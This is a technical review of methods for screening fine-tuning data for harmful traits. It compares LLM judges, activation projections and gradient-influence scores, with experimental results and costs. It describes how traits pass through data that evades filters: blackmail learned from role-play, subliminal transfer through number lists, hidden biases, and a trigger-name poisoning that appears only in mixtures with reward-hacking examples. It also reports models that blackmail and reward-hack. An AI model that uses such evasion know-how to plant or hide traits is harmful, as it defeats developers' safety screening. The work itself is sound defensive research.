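Engels and Nanda considered seven reasons why filtering might fail. One is subliminal learning, which Anthropic describes as the transmission of a trait through data that appears completely unrelated to it. For date confusion and blackmail, their experiments weaken most of the seven:

| Why filtering might fail | Evidence from the Gemini experiments |
|---|---|
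| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter and teach stronger forms of it | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student began from different initial weights |
| The data teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts whatever it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining data still suggests an assistant that would have the trait | Still plausible |
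| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining | Unlikely, because changing only the responses removed the trait |
| The choice of prompts teaches the trait, even with good responses | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, so no SFT data could remove it | Unlikely, because training on OLMo's responses removed it |

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. If a model learns to blackmail from harmless role-play, the role-play could be a mild form of the same trait or evidence about what kind of assistant the model is supposed to be. Either way, a stricter filter might eventually work, but it would have to remove a lot of ordinary data. The prompts may still be a cause of negative emotion, since changing them reduced it. The table is also based on OLMo's prompts, so it may not explain every failure of filtering on Gemini's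 own SFT data.

### Inherited traits in open models

The contrast between dropping and replacing responses has since appeared in open models too. Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in a version of the same scenario, while Nemotron 3 Super does so about 5% of the time. Fine-tuning Nemotron on Gemma's responses to 20,000 prompts raised its rate to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's responses to them with those of Qwen 3.5 9B, which rarely blackmails, lowered it to 8.7%. Blackmail did not transfer to a smaller Qwen base model.

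Negative emotion also passed from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen base model, even after a judge removed every response with any sign of it. Combining verdicts from several runs of the judge raised the number of removed responses from 1,011 to 1,988, but lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Nearly all of the additional responses were borderline cases. Removing responses that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the trained model from identifying as Gemma but did not make it less negative, which is further evidence that the trait does not depend on which model it identifies as.

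Censorship was the clearest case of a model learning a trait without visible examples of it. A small Llama model trained on Qwen's responses learned to deny documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen, although a judge found only four China-sensitive examples among the 20,000 in the training set. After the judge's filter removed those four, the trained model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 honestly answered questions about China lowered the rate to about 5%.

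### Thinly spread or already present

Filtering may have failed in these cases because the trait is spread thinly over the whole dataset. If each response contributes only a little, removing the top 10% leaves most of the signal behind. The date-confusion results fit this explanation, because the trait grew smoothly as Gemini's responses replaced a growing random share of OLMo's. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes another case, in which a teacher's sentiment passed to other model families even after researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset.

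Redundancy fits better than a thin spread, which does not explain why responses to 540 role-play prompts were enough to produce blackmail. Suppose 1,000 examples can each teach a trait, and any 300 of them are enough for the model to learn it. Even a perfect screen that removes the strongest 200 will leave 800, so the model will still learn the trait. Replacing those 200 with examples of the opposite behaviour could work, because the new examples would counteract the remaining 800.

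Another possible explanation is that the model already had the behaviour and SFT only drew it out by making it act as an assistant. Rosser and Lee favour this explanation for most of their behaviours. OLMo 3's mid-training data included Tulu 3, which Ai2 reused in the SFT dataset. Rosser and Lee tested the explanation in two separate ways. They started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", which encouraged it to answer like an assistant, and they counted only its usable answers. These checks brought its behaviours closer to those of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours they removed the difference entirely. But starting with "Okay" did not make the model refuse more often.

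This explanation does not cover validating feelings. The researchers think SFT did teach that behaviour, because a gap remained in these checks and in another test, where the mid-trained model continued a fine-tuned model's answer that had been cut off just before the behaviour appeared. So a behaviour can be new to the model and still be hard to filter out. The researchers also repeated two of the removal experiments starting from a version of OLMo without mid-training. If the behaviours had come mainly from mid-training, filtering should have worked much better there. It worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10% removal, but some of the models that showed less of a behaviour were also worse assistants.

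Gemini's traits are harder to explain this way, since the same base model showed no date confusion and much less blackmail when trained on another teacher's responses. Pretraining may have made the traits possible, but the choice of responses determined whether they appeared.

### Replacing responses instead of removing them

A third possible explanation is that removing data is a weak test of a score. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They trained four open models on 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 mixture for OLMo 2 and used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 that should most strengthen a behaviour and the 1,600 that should most weaken it. They then compared deleting each group, doubling its weight in the loss, and keeping its prompts but replacing the responses.

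The researchers mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting or doubling the examples had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses with abstentions worked much better. OLMo 2 7B originally abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. The rate rose to 50.2% when the researchers rewrote random examples, and to 59.7% and 63.3% when they rewrote the two groups chosen by influence.

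They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. These are OLMo 2 7B's average safety scores on five tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, where the unmodified data gave 80.5%:

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Double the weight | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Replace with refusals | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
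| Replace with compliance | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

The ranking looks useless for choosing which examples to delete, because removing random examples changed the score more than removing either group. Replacing responses showed that the ranking contains some information, at least about the examples predicted to strengthen refusal. When Luo and colleagues replaced those examples' responses with refusals, the score improved, but the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, worsened from 51.6% to 25.2%.

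Replacement tests something different from what the influence function estimates. The score predicts the effect of giving an existing response slightly more or less weight, whereas a rewritten response has a new gradient. In the abstention experiments, inserting abstentions worked well both in examples predicted to strengthen abstention and in examples predicted to weaken it. Ranking by the size of the influence, ignoring its sign, also worked about as well as the original ranking. EK-FAC may therefore have found prompts relevant to abstention without correctly identifying which responses encouraged it. A screen for harmful data needs the correct sign to separate examples that encourage the harmful behavior from those that discourage it.

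Selecting examples whose activations had high projections onto a direction for unanswerable questions worked about as well as selecting them by influence when the researchers replaced abstentions with attempts to answer. It did much worse when they inserted abstentions, probably because many of the examples it selected already contained them. The experiment did not include a language-model judge.

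Deletion may also have failed because Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5% of the data. On Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues got their largest reduction in jailbreaks by removing 20%. But doubling the number of deleted examples did not make deletion reliable in Luo and colleagues' abstention tests, whereas rewriting became more effective as they rewrote more examples. In Goodfire's results on OLMo 2, swapping the labels of flagged pairs also worked better than removing them.

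Removing whole examples may also be too coarse, since filtering individual tokens worked much better in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in pretraining, adding text about well-behaved AI systems helped much more than filtering out text about misaligned ones.

### What the failures mean for the three scores

The OLMo 3 results do little to distinguish the three kinds of score, because all of them failed on the same six behaviours. The same four methods had picked out risky financial advice to varying degrees, so they can work on some data. But OLMo 3's SFT data has no true labels to check a ranking against, so a filter could have failed there either because the score ranked the documents badly or because no set of 2,500 documents was responsible. The code-only models make the second explanation likely for most of the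 behaviours.

Refusal is the exception, and the judge and the probe did better than EK-FAC on it. This is only modest evidence for them, since it comes from one behaviour and one small training setup. Refusal is also easy to recognise in a response, which should help both methods.

In the Gemini experiments, Engels and Nanda chose prompts by guessing which content mattered and having a language model find it. They did not test gradient influence or activation projection, so their results count more directly against content filters than against those two methods, although redundancy would be a problem for any screen. A gradient score might have identified role-play before anyone guessed that it mattered, but removing the data it flagged would probably still have failed.

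Most of the OLMo behaviours are also ordinary chatbot habits, such as using bold text, and a model may acquire malice in a different way. To check this for a harmful trait, a developer can adapt the code-only experiment by training on a part of the dataset that seems unrelated to the trait before comparing screens. If the trait appears anyway, removing the top 10% of each score's ranking is unlikely to show which score is best.

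## Training data whose content shows nothing wrong

Gradient and activation scores should be most useful on data that a reader would approve. Researchers have demonstrated this advantage for some kinds of such data by removing the examples a score flagged and retraining the model. For other kinds, they have found a signal inside the model that a score might detect, but they have not yet used it to screen data.

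### Ordinary examples that weaken safety training

In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson showed in *What's in your safe data?* that ordinary instruction data can undo a model's safety training. They ranked examples by how much closer their gradients were to those of harmful answers than to those of safe ones, using only the first ten tokens of each response. According to Reddy and colleagues, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples contained no harmful content, but lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were unusually common among them.

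The model in that experiment trained only on the selected examples. The result therefore shows how much harm the examples ranked highest by gradient can do on their own, but not how much removing them from a large dataset would help. Filtering Tulu 3 with the same criterion gave little protection against jailbreaks.

The gradient filter behind SafeTulu worked better. It removed as much of Tulu 3 as the judge did, but from different places:

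| Part of Tulu 3 | Share the gradient filter removed | Share the judge removed |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| PersonaHub | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| Mathematics problems about personas | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| School mathematics (OpenMath) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| No Robots | 31.9% | 20.2% |

Reddy and colleagues then compared the words in removed and kept examples within each subset. Many NuminaMath solutions run Python code, and error messages from failed runs were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples. In PersonaHub, requests to write a Python function were 1.74 times as common among the removed examples, while problems involving calculus or differential equations were half as common. Among the problems about personas, the filter more often removed arithmetic word problems and kept problems that require setting up and simplifying equations.

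These ratios make the patterns look stronger than they are, because they compare examples only within a subset. The filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, so a ratio of 1.71 means it removed about 13% of the examples with a failed run, which is less than the 20% it removed from Tulu 3 as a whole. Most of the failed runs stayed in SafeTulu, so removing the rest can explain little of its advantage.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. One removed example, the message "hi" with a friendly greeting in reply, fits this idea well. But in CodeAlpaca the filter tended to remove general discussions of software architecture and keep answers with runnable code, and the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 major subsets. Reddy and colleagues call the patterns suggestive but not established. A direct test would be to delete only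 the NuminaMath examples with failed runs, retrain, and repeat the attacks.

### A teacher's preference in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, can occur through data that gives a judge even less to examine than bad Python code does. They told GPT-4.1 nano in a system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded the 23–38% of replies that broke the required format and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This student came to prefer owls, although its training data contained only numbers. In an informal replication, the student also became more likely to name the owl as its *least* favourite animal, so it may partly have just learned to say "owl".

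The teacher and the student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, this is enough for imitation to pass on the trait:

1. The teacher takes a small training step d that lowers some loss L, such as the loss on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". The step points along −∇L.
2. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.
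3. A student that trains to match the new output moves its own weights in the direction JᵀJd.
4. The dot product of the two steps is dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖², which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore lowers L too, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

The argument doesn't require the input to be related to L, so the input can be a list of numbers. But the proof covers only a single small step, unfiltered data, and a student that matches the teacher's full output. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that, more surprisingly, the effect also occurs when the student sees only the tokens the teacher sampled.

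Step 4 is encouraging for gradient influence, because a gradient score without a Hessian measures this kind of dot product. In a later experiment, the gradient for imitating the teacher stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for the trait over many training steps. Removing the aligned part of each update suppressed the trait without slowing the imitation. The gradients therefore contain information about the trait, but a weak average alignment doesn't guarantee that a score can be used to identify the lists that contribute most.

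A judge can find very little in such data to flag. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model that always answered in German to generate number lists, and kept only replies that were correctly formatted lists of integers. No German word could pass this filter, yet under some conditions students still learned to answer in German. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gisler and colleagues as showing that content filtering alone is unreliable against such transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* concludes that standard audits of the data would not catch the signal. Measuring a judge's precision and recall on number lists would give stronger evidence, but there is no obvious reason to expect either to be much better than chance.

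### A single direction behind the transfer

Activation projection might do better, because the trait appears to pass through one direction in the activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, first measured how the system prompt changes the teacher:

v_teacher = the average of h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x).

Here h is the activation vector at the point where the assistant's reply begins, and the average is over number prompts x. Similarly, v_student is the average difference between the trained student's activations and the original model's on the same prompts. v_student and v_teacher became more closely aligned as training went on. For a student trained on lists from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity with v_teacher stayed at about 0.1.

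Experiments showed that these directions help cause the transfer. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the activations while the teacher wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added v_teacher to an unprompted model, students trained on its lists acquired the trait. Resetting a trained student's activations along v_student to their original values removed more than half of the learned behaviour.

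Blank and colleagues could also predict which traits would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they measured how often the original model named it under steering and how often the student named it after training. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the four animals that the steered model never named did not transfer at all. Before training a model on output from another copy of it, a developer could therefore test whether any direction steers the model toward a suspected trait. If none does, subliminal transfer of that trait seems unlikely.

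Finding the examples that carry the trait is a different problem. Blank and colleagues measured how steering changed a model's loss on a teacher's lists. Steering a model along its own trait direction reliably lowered its loss on lists it had written itself, but steering OLMo along its own directions raised its loss on Qwen's lists. For a small amount of steering along v, the fall in loss is proportional to −vᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Kowal and colleagues reached the same quantity in their derivation, just before they replaced −g with an activation difference.

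The result therefore supports combining a trait direction with a gradient more than it supports projection alone. Training on a list of numbers can strengthen an owl direction even if the model's activations don't point along that direction when it reads the list. Blank and colleagues used the directions to explain the transfer, not to screen data, so the expectation that either score would work on such lists is still unconfirmed.

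The signal may also be too weak to identify single examples. Blank and colleagues found that the activation gradients had a small but consistent component along the steering direction. Suppose that component shifts each list's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for separating biased from clean lists would be 0.53, but the average over 10,000 biased lists would lie ten standard errors from the clean average. A developer could learn that a dataset had a biased teacher without learning which examples to remove. That might be enough if one teacher wrote the whole dataset, since the developer could replace all of it.

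Such a screen would need to use the model the developer plans to train, because the directions did not carry over between model families. The type of training matters too. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with low-rank training such as LoRA, and only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. They explain the optimiser's role by noting that a few weights have very large gradients, which outweigh the small component along the trait direction in ordinary gradient descent, whereas Adam's scaling preserves it. Clarke and colleagues did see transfer when they updated all of a model's weights, although in most of those runs it disappeared later in training.

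### Which random numbers favour elephants

The clearest demonstration that gradient influence can detect something no reader could is in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), which used uniform random numbers from 0 to 999 as the replies to 19,990 requests to continue a list. The replies could not have encoded a preference, because no teacher model or any other model had chosen the numbers.

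They first trained Llama-3.2-1B on all the numbers. Using the trained model, they averaged the gradients for answering "elephant" to 50 questions about its favourite animal, and subtracted the average for 16 other animals. The dot product of this target with each number's gradient estimated whether training on that number would favour elephants. They then trained new copies of the original model on the same lists, leaving some of the numbers out of the loss. They also tried scores from the untrained model:

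| Numbers left out of the loss | "Elephant" rate, scores from the trained model | "Elephant" rate, scores from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% that most disfavoured elephants | 50% | 25–28% |
| 27% that most disfavoured elephants | 80% | 25–28% |
| 10% that most favoured elephants | 1% | 12% |
| 27% that most favoured elephants | about 0% | 3% |

The original model answered "elephant" 17% of the time, and leaving out numbers chosen at random gave rates between 18% and 21%. This control matters because almost any fine-tuning can change a model's stated preferences, as *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* cautions. The scores were also informative across the whole ranking, since the rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% when Long and Paulo left out one tenth of the numbers at a time.

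Long and Paulo tested all 17 animals, so their results are less likely to reflect a lucky choice of animal. Leaving out the numbers that disfavoured an animal raised the rate from 2% to 54% for cats and from 13% to 47% for lions. The rate rose only to about 6–8% for snakes and dragons, and it barely changed for polar bears. Leaving out the favourable numbers lowered every animal's rate to about zero.

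The bottom half of the table matters most for screening because it shows what happens when a developer removes the data that promotes a behaviour. Scores from the model before fine-tuning worked reasonably well for choosing which data to remove, although they worked poorly for choosing data that would make the model like elephants more. The removal result is promising for screening before fine-tuning, but the original model already liked elephants fairly often, and suppressing an existing preference may be easier than preventing a new one.

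The experiment also favoured gradients in other ways. The behaviour was a one-word answer, whereas a trait such as malice can appear in many different answers. The evaluation questions were close paraphrases of those used to build the target. Long and Paulo also scored individual numbers, while most screens remove whole examples. The best numbers to leave out differed between models, even when the models differed only in seed or data order.

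### Covert biases in ordinary responses

Developers are more likely to train on another model's answers than on random numbers. The blackmail and date confusion in Google DeepMind's Gemini experiments came from such answers. Motivated reasoning, in which a model rationalises a choice it already favours, can also pass from teacher to student. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained Qwen students on a motivated reasoner's answers to dilemmas where either option was allowed. The students learned to rationalise breaking a rule, although a judge looking only for violations would have found none in that data.

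Detecting traits like these requires data where the hidden bias is known. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer datasets for this purpose. Each poisoned dataset contains a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, and the teacher favours a particular person, country or religion. A matching clean dataset comes from a teacher without the bias. Rosser and colleagues developed GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying the bias without a prior description of it.

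These results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a language model's summary of the post, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The teacher and student were both Gemma 3 12B, and the four biases favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK. Although filtering had removed overt references to them, GradDiff associated the four datasets with US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. An alternative, ActDiff, gave labels less clearly related to the biases. If these results are right, gradients can reveal what kind of bias a dataset contains even when its author has tried to hide it.

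The labels also suggest that the text was not completely innocent. British spelling is visible to anyone who thinks to look for it, and a judge that knows the teacher favours the UK could search for it. Rosser and colleagues compared such a judge with MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run, and with SwapMagic, a new variant for choosing which answers to swap for clean ones. They replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean counterparts, retrained the student, and measured how often it mentioned the favoured subject:

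| How the researchers chose the 1% | Mention rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

The judge did better than chance, but MAGIC reduced the mention rate by almost three times as much. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether gradients can find harmful training data better than reading can. Both methods had information about the bias, so the difference is not just due to one having that information and the other lacking it.

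SwapMagic's further gain makes sense because the best answer to delete may not be the best one to replace. Replacement generally worked better than deletion, as it had in Google DeepMind's experiments. But replacing answers at random also helped, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data rather than from finding bad data. Replacement also requires a clean version of each answer being replaced, which may not exist if every available teacher shares the bias.

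Rosser and colleagues reportedly describe their test as unrealistically favourable, because it is unusually easy to estimate how changes to this data will affect training. Their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. MAGIC's success here therefore doesn't show that it could find the source of an inherited trait in a developer's own post-training data. The biases were also preferences for particular subjects, such as the UK, which are much narrower than a tendency to deceive or manipulate.

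### Examples that become harmful only in a mixture

In October 2026, an Anthropic stress test showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Better scores for each example might catch more of this data, but they would not catch all of it, because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset.

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with inoculation prompting, a technique meant to prevent misalignment. Developers take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour and add an instruction that openly asks for it, so that the model learns to behave that way only when asked. In this case the examples showed reward hacking, where the assistant exploits how a task is marked instead of doing it properly. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training.

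The researchers then trained on sets of the same size in which only 20% of the examples were reward hacks. The rest were the original model's harmless answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary system prompt. The misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, even though the sets contained far fewer reward hacks. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before training, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed the change. Under a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention reward hacking, the rate was 9.5%.

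These rates are each run's peak during training, so they are somewhat high, and they come from three runs of a small model. But the same pattern appeared in experiments with much larger effects. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists from the German-speaking teacher, all in reply to a user named Michael, and the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that an ordinary teacher had written for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the full mixture had no such effect, so longer training does not explain the result.

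The effect seems to depend on contrast. When the researchers removed the users' names from every example, the model no longer learned to answer in German. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instruction data raised the misalignment rate to only 9.7%, and mathematics word problems did not raise it.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. It predicts the trait from two features, the task (such as continuing a list) and the trigger (such as the name Michael):

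1. Let t and m be the weights on the task and the trigger. The n_p poisoned examples have both features and show the trait, so their error is n_p(1 − t − m)².
2. The n_c clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. If q measures how similar their task is, from 0 to 1, they add an error of q·n_c·t².
3. A penalty, at² + cm², keeps both weights small. The model assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much more prominent feature than a name.
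4. Minimising the total gives m = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

The weight m is how strongly the trait should appear when the trigger occurs without the task, as in an ordinary conversation with Michael. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, m is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. With only the poisoned examples, either the task or the name could explain the trait, and the penalty favors the task. The clean examples rule out the task as the explanation.

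A poisoned example would get the same score in both datasets from a judge, or from any projection or gradient method that uses the starting model. But by the same formula, the derivative of m with respect to a poisoned example's weight is about 570 times larger in the mixture than in the poisoned data alone. A gradient score computed after training on the whole mixture might therefore detect examples that seem harmless on their own. Clarke and colleagues did not test this, and their regression model leaves out most of what happens inside a language model.

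Even in the regression model, individual scores would not show that the clean data had made the poisoned examples dangerous, although a screen would correctly flag the poisoned examples themselves. Together, the 100,000 clean examples raise m by 0.73, but their derivatives in the final mixture add up to less than 0.01 because each one matters very little once the others are present.

This is a particular risk when developers check new data before merging it with what they already have. If they fine-tune a model on the new batch alone and find no misalignment, the batch could still have an effect in the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before combining data from several sources. The model would then have fewer distinctive features to learn as triggers for the trait.

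## Measured costs and what each method needs before it can run

Scoring a million training examples can cost from about $20 to more than $1,000. The price depends as much on the size of the model that computes the score as on the kind of score. Testing a screen usually costs more than running it. Rosser and Lee spent most of their time and money on retraining, and needed more than two hours to produce a single curve of a behaviour against the amount of data removed.

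### Running times and prices

A GPU-hour in the table is one graphics processor working for an hour. The H100 and H200 are Nvidia data-centre processors. The last column assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of examples, and its dollar figures use Goodfire's price of $2.50 per H100-hour.

| Method | Study | Data scored | Measured cost | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
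| Projection difference | Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Concept Influence | Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples | 1,170 seconds | 325 hours |
| Influence function | Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples | 1,161 seconds | 323 hours |
| Probe | Goodfire | 378,000 pairs | 12 H100-hours ($30) | $79 |
| LESS | Goodfire | 378,000 pairs | 128 H100-hours ($320) | $850 |
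| GPT-5-mini as judge | Goodfire | 378,000 pairs | $500 | $1,320 |
| EK-FAC | Rosser and Lee | 25,000 documents | 16 H200-hours | 640 H200-hours |
| SimpleLoRIF | Reddy and colleagues | 939,343 examples | 8.1 H100-hours | 8.7 H100-hours ($22) |

Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Kowal and colleagues timed the two gradient methods without the inverse Hessian, so the full gap between gradients and projections is larger than their factor of 20. Each pair Goodfire scored had two responses to process. Rosser and Lee's documents included long reasoning and could run to 8,192 tokens. They spent most of their EK-FAC time estimating the curvature of the loss. A developer can do that from a sample, so 640 H200-hours is probably too high for a million documents. The judge's $500 is what an API provider charged, which may not reflect the computation used.

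Goodfire's probe took 0.057 GPU-seconds per response, which matches plain projection's 57 seconds for 1,000 examples if Kowal and colleagues used one GPU of similar speed. Both methods need only a single pass through a model with roughly 7 billion parameters. Projection difference is slower because the model also has to write its own response to every prompt.

SimpleLoRIF needed less compute than the probe, even though it computes gradients, because it used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and backpropagated through only four blocks. Reddy and colleagues also tried other ways to reduce compute. Changing the size of the random projections made little difference, truncating texts saved time but seemed risky for long documents, and shrinking the model reduced quality too much in that test.

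### Whether gradients cost more than a judge

Goodfire spent about a third less on LESS than on the judge. The judge was also the most expensive method in Rosser and Lee's comparison, which appears to cover five behaviours, and EK-FAC was the second most expensive. But other choices of model would reverse this order.

A rough count of the computation shows why. The work in a forward pass grows with the number of parameters, and a full backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass. A full gradient therefore costs about three forward passes, while a judge needs one, plus the work of reading its instructions and writing its verdict:

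| Score | Parameters × passes (billions) |
|---|---|
| Full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model | 21 |
| Verdict from an 8-billion-parameter judge | a little over 8 |
| SimpleLoRIF with a 0.6-billion-parameter model | a little over 0.6 |

By this count, an 8-billion-parameter judge uses less than half as much compute as full gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model, but about 13 times as much as SimpleLoRIF. The gradient filter that produced SafeTulu therefore probably used much less compute than the Qwen 3 8B judge it outperformed. Among gradient methods, Paulo and colleagues found cosine similarity much faster than EK-FAC.

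### What each method needs

Running costs leave out the work of preparing a score, which differs a lot between methods:

| Method | Model required | Other inputs | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Any capable language model, including one behind an API | A rubric or a description of the trait | Before training |
| Plain projection | The starting model's weights | A direction for a named trait | Before training |
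| Projection difference | The starting model's weights | A trait direction and the model's own response to every prompt | Before training |
| Compliance direction | The starting model's weights | 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal | Before training |
| SimpleLoRIF | The weights of a small open model | Sample harmful answers (43,469 for SafeTulu) | Before training |
| LESS | An adapter trained on 5% of the data | Sample harmful answers | After a short training run |
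| Goodfire's probe | The models from before and after DPO | Prompts on which their behaviour differs | After training |
| EK-FAC, as Paulo and colleagues used it | A misaligned model | Its answers to test questions, with a grader's scores | After training |
| MAGIC | A training run the developer controls | A measure of the behaviour | After training |

Preparing a scoring method can cost more than running it. Goodfire's $30 covers only scoring the preference data with a finished probe. To find the 150 prompts behind the probe, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, from two models. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses for toxicity, whereas the judge scored only 756,000 responses in the preference data. At the same price per response, grading the 3.2 million would have cost about $2,100, although short refusals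 would have made it cheaper. The $320 for LESS also excludes this cost.

Most trait directions need far less preparation, because few developers have to isolate such a specific behaviour. The compliance direction in Zhang and colleagues' *DataShield* needs only 200 responses and no fine-tuned model. Using its scores to remove a fifth of an ordinary instruction dataset cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 61.75% to 32.5% on one test.

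A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's API does not have the model's weights. It can still screen its data with a judge, or use a different, open model to compute gradients and activations. Only the provider can compute gradients and activations from the model that will be trained.

### Screening before training and diagnosis afterwards

A developer who screens data before training has to decide in advance what to look for. Screening after training lets the developer use the model's bad answers as the target, but it requires two training runs, one before filtering and one on the filtered data.

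For emergent misalignment, gradient methods may leave no choice, since SimpleLoRIF could barely detect insecure code until a model had trained on it.

LESS compromises by training for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, which takes about a fifth as many steps as one epoch on all of it. The resulting gradients carry some information about the new data, but a sample this small may contain too few bad examples to misalign the model.

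Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), who describe an open-source library of gradient methods in *Bergson*, advise developers to choose, from the methods their resources allow, the one closest to full differentiation through training. MAGIC differentiates through training exactly, but it needs intermediate states of the training run. A developer who downloads only the final weights of Llama or Qwen can therefore apply it to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training. The computation in MAGIC's original algorithm grows slightly faster than the length of the run. Quirke and colleagues offer a version whose computation grows in proportion to the run's length but which stores more checkpoints.

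### The cost of a second behaviour

If a developer has screened a dataset for malice and then wants to screen it for sycophancy, a judge has to read everything again, which would cost another $500 for OLMo 2's preference data. Ten separate passes would cost $5,000. Asking about all ten traits in one prompt would avoid most of the cost of rereading, but the developer would need to know the traits in advance.

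If the developer has stored the activations, screening for a new trait requires a new direction and one dot product per example. An average activation vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, or 8 gigabytes for a million examples. But the new trait may be clearest at a different layer, and storing 32 layers would take about 260 gigabytes. Projection difference also requires the activations of the model's own responses, which the model has to generate only once.

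A developer can store gradients in the same way. SimpleLoRIF keeps 64 numbers for each weight matrix. If it covers the seven main matrices in each of four blocks, it stores 1,792 numbers per example, or about 3.4 gigabytes for all of Tulu 3. To screen for sycophancy, the developer would compute gradients for a set of sycophantic answers and compare them with the stored ones. Reddy and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it.

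*LoRIF* measured the cost of new searches once the data had been indexed. These are the results for 1,000 queries on OLMo 3 7B's fine-tuning data:

| What is stored | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 17 GiB | 7 seconds |
| Gradients compressed by LoRIF | 81 GiB | 36 seconds |
| Gradients compressed by an earlier method, LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds |

The first pass over the data still takes a lot of compute, and heavy compression makes the scores less accurate. EK-FAC in its usual form can reuse its curvature estimate for a new search, because the estimate does not depend on the behaviour, but it does not store the training gradients and has to recompute them. On GPT-2 small, EK-FAC took 20 hours to run 487 queries, compared with about 3 seconds for the smallest LoRIF store.

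Quirke and colleagues recommend storing gradients when a developer expects many queries. Otherwise, their library can compare each gradient with a fixed set of targets and then discard it, which saves storage and avoids lossy compression. MAGIC has no equivalent store, so each new behaviour requires differentiating through the training run again.

Gradient influence scores computed for one model work only partly for another. The other method called *DataShield* is designed to let developers filter a dataset once and use it for many target models. Reddy and colleagues have released an online tool for filtering Tulu 3. Developers whose datasets share sources with Tulu 3 can use the tool to check those parts without computing new gradients.

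### A cheap score followed by an expensive one

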